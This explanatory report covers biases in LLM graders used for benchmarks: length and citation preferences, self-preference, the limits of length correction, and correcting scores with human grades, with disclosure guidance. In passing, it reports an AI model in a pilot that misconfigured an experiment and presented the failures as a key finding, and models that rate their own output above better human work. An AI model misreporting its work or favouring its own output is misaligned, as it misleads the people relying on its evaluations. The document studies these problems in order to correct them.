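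Reviewing the verdict improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of grader and bias. The largest gain was on pairs where the wrong answer was longer, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. The warning worked better than the review when a wrong answer contained invented academic citations. Of Claude's 106 mistakes on such answers, the warning corrected 62 and the review only 28. Claude often flagged a citation as false but still rated its verdict as unbiased.

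Self-preference was not one of the seven biases. The researchers checked whether Claude was easier on a verdict when told it was its own, and found almost no difference, but this did not test whether Claude favours answers it wrote.

The evidence on related forms of favouritism is less encouraging. Li and colleagues used human verdicts to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answers than wrongly rejected them. The gap was 17.8 percentage points originally, 18.3 with instructions meant to reduce bias, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The prompt that compares answers on one quality at a time is more promising, although most of its benefit came from a single model.

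A review adds at least one more step to every verdict, and it worked best when the instructions named the bias. On the test of longer answers, Claude's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when the instructions named the bias, but only to 94.8% when they mentioned just "any systematic bias".

### When correcting for length makes a ranking worse

Many benchmarks adjust scores for length because graders tend to favour long answers. This helps only if the extra length does not reflect better answers. Suppose Cedar scores Alder 2 points above Birch, and Alder's answers are 100 words longer on average. Alder may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and Cedar may add 2 points for every extra 100 words. Any mixture of the two explanations would produce the same scores.

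In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues, in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that ordinary pairwise comparisons cannot separate these explanations. In their model, the comparisons reveal only this sum:

*apparent quality = true quality + length bias × length*

Raising the estimated bias toward longer answers and lowering the estimated quality of those answers by the right amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. This held on 48 sets of real verdicts, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate bias from quality. A correction that uses only the verdicts must therefore assume how length and quality are related, usually that they are unrelated.

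That assumption was reasonable on LLMBar, which includes worse answers designed to look attractive. Correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 86% on one set of questions, though the researchers used human verdicts to fit the correction.

On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by people, longer summaries tended to be better. After correcting for length, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers, it found 52% of the best answers, down from 58%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because its reference rankings came from GPT-4, which may be biased towards long answers.

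The same limit applies to self-preference when one of the candidates is the only grader.

One way to check whether a grader favours longer answers is to write each answer in a short and a long version with the same content. If the grader consistently prefers the long version, the preference must come from the presentation. Evaluators can also test a correction for length on a small set of trusted verdicts, and use it only if the corrected scores agree with those verdicts at least as well as the original scores do. With at least 10 verdicts, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 it approved only 59% of the corrections that would have helped.

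### When ties hide real differences

Telling a grader to ignore appearances can also make it overlook differences in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, September 2026) studied graders' preference for answers that display citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions. A series of stricter instructions removed this preference. The last required a tie unless one answer was clearly more correct.

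They also made the graders much worse at recognising moderate differences. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the answer that included citations skipped or weakened a necessary reasoning step. Two people, judging independently, both rated the complete answer better in 91 of the pairs.

| Grader | Chose the better answer, ordinary instructions | Chose the better answer, strictest instructions |
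|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 11% |

Most of the other verdicts became ties. The strictest instructions were an extreme test, but a milder version that told graders to put correctness first also reduced Claude's figure, to 71.5%. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the graders still chose correctly at least 93% of the time, so a developer who tested the instructions only on obvious mistakes would not notice the damage.

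Lost distinctions are a particular problem for peer systems, whose answers often differ only moderately. Suppose Elm wins 60% of comparisons with Alder and loses 40%, a lead of 20 points. If new instructions turn four-fifths of the verdicts into ties, the lead shrinks to 4 points. The margin of error shrinks by a smaller proportion, so the benchmark needs about five times as many questions to show that Elm is ahead.

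Zhao and colleagues restored most of the graders' lost ability to tell better answers from worse ones by splitting the task in two. The grader first summarised each answer's conclusion, reasoning and omissions, leaving out its citations, and then compared the summaries. The three commercial graders again chose the better answer at least 97% of the time, but this cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single verdict. Part of the improvement may come from having the grader record what is missing in the first step.

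Benchmark designers can test new grading instructions on two small sets of answer pairs before adopting them. One set should contain pairs that people consider equally good, which the grader should call ties. The other should contain pairs with a modest difference that people agree on. A rise in ties on this second set means that the instructions are hiding differences the ranking needs to measure.

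## Correcting automated scores with human grades

Peer consensus and grader swaps miss a preference that all the graders share. Human grades on a random sample of answers can reveal and correct this error. But this is expensive, because telling two peer systems apart can take thousands of human grades, and a model grader may do little to reduce that number.

### Why agreement among graders is not enough

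Suppose Cedar grades a test of 100 true-or-false questions using its own answers as the key, and 20 of those answers are wrong. Elm and Alder both correctly answer the 80 questions that Cedar gets right. Of the 20 that Cedar gets wrong, Elm answers 5 correctly and Alder answers 10, so Alder is better by 90 to 85.

Cedar marks each of those extra correct answers as wrong and gives credit when a candidate repeats Cedar's own mistake, so it scores Elm at 95 and Alder at 90. A second grader that made the same 20 mistakes would give identical scores, and the two graders would agree on the wrong ranking.

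*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that using a grader model's answers as the key always reverses the ranking on two-option questions if the candidates correctly answer every question the grader does. Real models don't fully meet that condition. With Llama 3 70B's answers (79% of them correct) as the key for MMLU, the ranking of the ten leading models changed considerably but did not reverse completely.

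A grader that usually agrees with people can still rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose it agrees with human verdicts on 85% of each candidate's answers. In the worst case, its mistakes raise one candidate's score by 15 points and lower its rival's by 15, which would erase a 30-point lead. Guaranteeing the order of two candidates 2 points apart would take more than 99% agreement on each. Real mistakes usually cancel to some extent, but the agreement rate does not show how much.

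### Measuring the grader's error on a sample

The correction estimates the grader's average error on answers that people have also graded, then removes it from the full result:

*corrected score = grader's average on all items + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the sampled items*

The same formula works for a lead. The value for each question is then Alder's grade minus Elm's.

Suppose Cedar grades both candidates on 10,000 questions and gives Alder a 6-point lead. People grade both candidates' answers to 400 of those questions, chosen at random. On this sample, Cedar gives Alder a lead 4 points larger than people do, so the corrected lead is 6 − 4 = 2 points.

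The difference between the human and automated leads has a standard deviation of 50 points across questions. The standard error is 50 / √400, or 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of 4.9 points. Alder's true lead could plausibly be anywhere from −2.9 to +6.9, so the sample doesn't settle which model ranks higher. It also doesn't establish that Cedar overstates Alder's lead, because the estimated error of 4 points is smaller than its margin, which is also 4.9 points.

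To shrink the margin to 2 points, people would have to grade

*n = (1.96 × 50 / 2)² ≈ 2,400 questions*

Each question has two answers, so this requires about 4,800 human grades. The grading would cost $4,000 to $6,000 at the pay and speed that Yang and colleagues assumed, and more if specialists did it.

This calculation makes several simplifications:

- It treats the human grades as correct and the sample as random.
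- It assumes that the standard deviation would still be 50 in a larger sample.
- It ignores the error from Cedar having graded only 10,000 questions. If Cedar's own leads also had a standard deviation of 50, including this error would raise the margin on the 400-question sample from 4.9 to 5.0 points.
- It makes the margin equal to the lead, which is a low target. If Alder's true lead is exactly 2 points, the estimate will fall short of 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes about 4,900 questions.

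### How many human grades a grader can save

Cedar's grades help here only if they tend to rise and fall with the human ones. Suppose the human leads have a standard deviation of 60. With 400 questions, the margin would be 5.9 points using human grades alone and 4.9 using Cedar's as well. Matching that smaller margin with human grades alone would take (60/50)², or 1.44, times as many human-graded questions. But if the human leads had a standard deviation of only 40, human grades alone would give a margin of 3.9, and the correction would make the estimate less precise.

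Dorner and colleagues analyse a refined version that avoids this by weighting the grader's verdicts according to how well they predict human ones. The weight falls to zero when the grader's verdicts are no help. Statisticians call this family of methods prediction-powered inference.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any correction of this kind can save. They assume that:

- every answer is either acceptable or not, and the human verdict is the truth;
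- people grade a random sample, while the grader can grade as many more answers as needed;
- the corrected score is right on average;
- the grader agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the candidate's answers are acceptable.

The last assumption expresses the idea that the grader is no better than the candidate. It is also a low standard, because a grader that passed every answer without reading it would agree with people exactly as often as the candidate was right.

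The argument has two steps. The first shows that the saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the grader's verdicts and the human ones:

*largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)*

Even unlimited automated verdicts leave a share 1 − *ρ*² of the variation in human verdicts unpredictable, and only more human grades can reduce the resulting uncertainty. The second step shows that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 under the last assumption, so the factor cannot exceed 2. People must still grade at least half as many answers as they would without the grader.

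An example shows where the 2 comes from. Suppose Alder answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A grader no better than Alder makes at least 100 mistakes in grading those answers. The most useful grader of this kind would reject all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so only half of the answers it rejects would be wrong. This gives a *ρ*² of 0.44 and a saving factor of 1.8. If Alder were right 99% of the time, the factor would be 1.98.

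Actual savings were often smaller. On MMLU, the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader and experts' preferences as the ground truth, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it.

Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

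A better grader can save more human grading. If it makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the limit rises from 2 to 4. This could happen on tasks that are much easier to check than to do, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised grader.

The theorem is less directly useful for a head-to-head comparison between peers. If people prefer Alder's answer to Elm's 52% of the time, any useful grader will agree with them more often than that, so the last assumption fails. The formula with *ρ* still applies. In an even match where the grader's mistakes help both candidates equally, *ρ* is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A grader that agrees with people on 80% of comparisons has a *ρ* of 0.6 and a saving factor of at most 1.56. It would have to agree on more than 85% for the factor to exceed 2.

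### Correcting for two kinds of mistake

When grades are simply right or wrong, a grader can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both error rates from human-graded answers and use them to correct the score:

*corrected score = (raw score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)*

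In the paper's main example, the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A candidate that is right half the time receives a raw score of 60%, which the formula corrects to (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. Without the correction, this grader overrates candidates whose true score is below 75% and underrates those above it. It also shrinks the difference between any two candidates' scores by 40%.

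If the two rates are the same for every candidate, the raw scores still give the right order. Self-preference makes the rates differ between candidates. The next table gives an invented case in which Alder grades itself and Elm, and both models answer correctly 80% of the time.

| | Alder | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 30% |
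| Raw score | 82% | 78% |
| Corrected with Elm's rates for both | 86.7% | 80% |
| Corrected with each candidate's own rates | 80% | 80% |

Using one set of error rates for both candidates increases Alder's false lead from 4 points to 6.7. A correction can therefore make favouritism worse unless people have graded enough answers from each candidate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any use of shared error rates, and warns that even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when candidates are nearly tied.

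Measuring the rates also adds uncertainty. With this grader and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that placing one candidate's true score within a 10-point range takes about 200 human-graded answers, even if the grader has marked an unlimited number of answers. Comparing peer models takes far more human-graded answers.

The method works even if the human-graded sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the benchmark, as long as the automated grader's error rates are the same in both. Evaluators can therefore collect human grades where they help most. They start with a small pilot, for instance ten right and ten wrong answers, and then add more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

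With few human grades, estimates of the grader's error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) proposes restricting those rates to a plausible range. Under that restriction, its method searches for the candidate's failure rate and the grader's two error rates that together best explain all the human and automated verdicts.

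Shen and colleagues estimate the bounds from the same human grades, although the bounds could also come from outside knowledge of the grader. If people identify 20 failures and the grader catches 16 of them, the method puts the grader's true detection rate between roughly 67% and 87%. More human grades narrow the range.

The bounds reduced the mean squared error, a measure that combines bias and random error, by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Collecting 10% more human grades would achieve roughly the same reduction. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

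Using bounds introduces a small bias whenever the true rate lies outside them, which should happen about a quarter of the time with the 75% ranges that Shen and colleagues use. This bias is often worth accepting when estimating one model's failure rate, but it is riskier when ranking two close candidates because it may push their estimates in opposite directions.

### Choosing which answers people grade

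The simplest sound method is to draw questions at random from the benchmark and have people grade the answers from every close candidate. Using the same questions for every candidate removes much of the variation due to question difficulty. The evaluators should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding grades until one candidate pulls ahead will eventually find a winner by chance.

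People need to grade some of the questions on which model graders agree, because checking only the disputed ones would miss the errors that the graders share. Evaluators can sample disputed questions more heavily, but they must then weight the results by how common each kind of question is.

Suppose several graders agree on 8,000 of the 10,000 questions in the earlier example and disagree on the other 2,000. People grade 200 of each kind and find that Cedar overstates Alder's lead by 2 points on the unanimous questions and by 12 on the disputed ones. Weighting each error by its share of the 10,000 questions gives the correct overall error, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points. A simple average of the 400 results would give 7 points, wrongly turning Alder's corrected 2-point lead into a 1-point deficit.

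If the developers adjusted the grader's instructions to match one set of human grades, they should use a different set for the correction. Otherwise, the grader will look more accurate on the human-graded sample than it is on the rest of the benchmark.

### Blinding people and handling disagreement

Human graders should not see the candidates' names, the model grader's verdict or the current ranking. If they see the verdict, they might be swayed to agree with it, which would make the model grader's error look smaller than it is. A script should shuffle the answers, and the same person should grade both candidates' answers to a question so that a strict grader is strict with both.

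Removing model names may not be enough, because people can also learn to recognise a model's style. They can also share an automated grader's preference for long, confident or well-formatted answers, and the correction will then leave that preference in place. Clear criteria, access to sources and enough time to check facts reduce the risk. Raters of difficult work need to be specialists. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose majority verdict may be less accurate than the candidate model.

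Even careful raters disagree, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that agreement between human raters in existing benchmarks is often below the levels researchers conventionally accept. It recommends measures that correct for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, because simple percentage agreement can be misleading. For example, two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time.

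What to do about disagreement depends on its cause:

- If the raters make random slips, their grades are still right on average, and the slips only widen the margin of error.
- If the instructions are ambiguous, the evaluators should rewrite them and have people grade the affected answers again without seeing their first grades.
- If one rater has missed a fact, a third person can settle the dispute under a rule chosen before grading began.
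- If the raters want different things from an answer, there may be no single correct ranking. Alder might lead among doctors and Elm among patients, and the benchmark should report both results.

Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either agree or have resolved their differences under such a rule, so the reported margins of error do not include uncertainty from disagreement between graders.

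If raters can give each candidate 400 grades, grading 400 questions once usually gives a smaller margin of error than grading 200 questions twice. A new question reduces the error from both the choice of questions and the raters' random mistakes, while a second grade on the same question reduces only the error from mistakes. This reasoning fails if only two or three people do all the grading, because their personal tastes won't average out however many questions they grade. To measure agreement, evaluators can have two people independently grade a random subset of perhaps 100 questions.

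### A hand-graded comparison of two leading models

Epoch AI had people grade the work of six current models on tasks from its own research and publishing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

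These percentages are the share of criteria that a model's work met, as *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains in its account of the October round. Some criteria are much easier than others, and a score of 65% still means the model failed the task. In one pilot experiment, the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that misread the experiment in the same way might have given credit for the finding.

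The hand-graded gap does not show that the index suffers from self-preference, because the two comparisons measure different work, and a model can be strong in one area and weaker in another. In Epoch's index for the previous generation, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

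The hand-graded results cannot be used to correct the index either, because the formula requires human and automated grades for the same answers. Here, people graded one set of tasks and the index summarises another, so subtracting one score from the other would mix a difference in grading with a difference in skill.

In this comparison, Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This could be self-preference, a general preference for model-written text, or a failure to understand what made the human work better. The finding shows that the models could not replace the human graders on these tasks, but it does not show how they would rank one another.

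The 17-point gap is large, but hand grading usually covers few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error for 11 tasks would be about 17 points. Human grades remove the model grader's bias, but not the uncertainty from so few tasks.

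### What a published ranking should disclose

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model graders. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

1. Grade the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the criteria are ambiguous.
2. Compare the grader with human experts, using measures that allow for chance agreement. Otherwise, a lenient grader can look accurate on a test set in which most answers are good.
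3. Use separate graders for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and have at least two different models assess the same output.

The second part matters most for detecting a shared preference, which the other two can miss. Google also recommends using agreement between models to notice, without immediate human review, when grading quality declines. This can reveal a sudden change in one grader.

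Official guidance is more general. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also asked for comments from people who use evaluations to make purchasing decisions.

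In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions. Relying on a sample of human grades adds uncertainty to both estimates. The second also has uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, so its margin of error is larger. Someone choosing a model usually needs the second estimate.

A July 2026 document on automated evaluations from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to interpret results. Readers of a ranking therefore have to judge for themselves whether a lead is large enough, which they can do only if the publisher provides the information they need.

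*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* offers a more specific checklist for reports. Combined with the guidance from Google and NIST, it suggests that a ranking of peer systems should disclose:

- the exact versions of the question writer, graders and candidates, any known connections between them, and the grading instructions;
- the raw scores, the corrected scores and the method of correction;
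- how many answers from each candidate people graded, how the evaluators chose them, and what the raters could see;
- how often the grader accepted right and wrong answers from each candidate, with margins of error;
- how well the raters agreed after allowing for chance, and how the evaluators settled disputes;
- the margin of error for each lead between neighbours, and whether it includes the choice of questions, the human sample and repeated grading;
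- how the order and the leads changed with other graders.

Publishing the answers and individual verdicts as well would let other people repeat the grading, unless the questions have to stay secret.

The main result of the invented comparison would fit in two sentences: "Alder leads Elm by 6 points when Cedar grades. After correction with blind human grades on 400 randomly chosen questions, the lead is 2 points (95% range −3 to +7), so we cannot tell which model is better."
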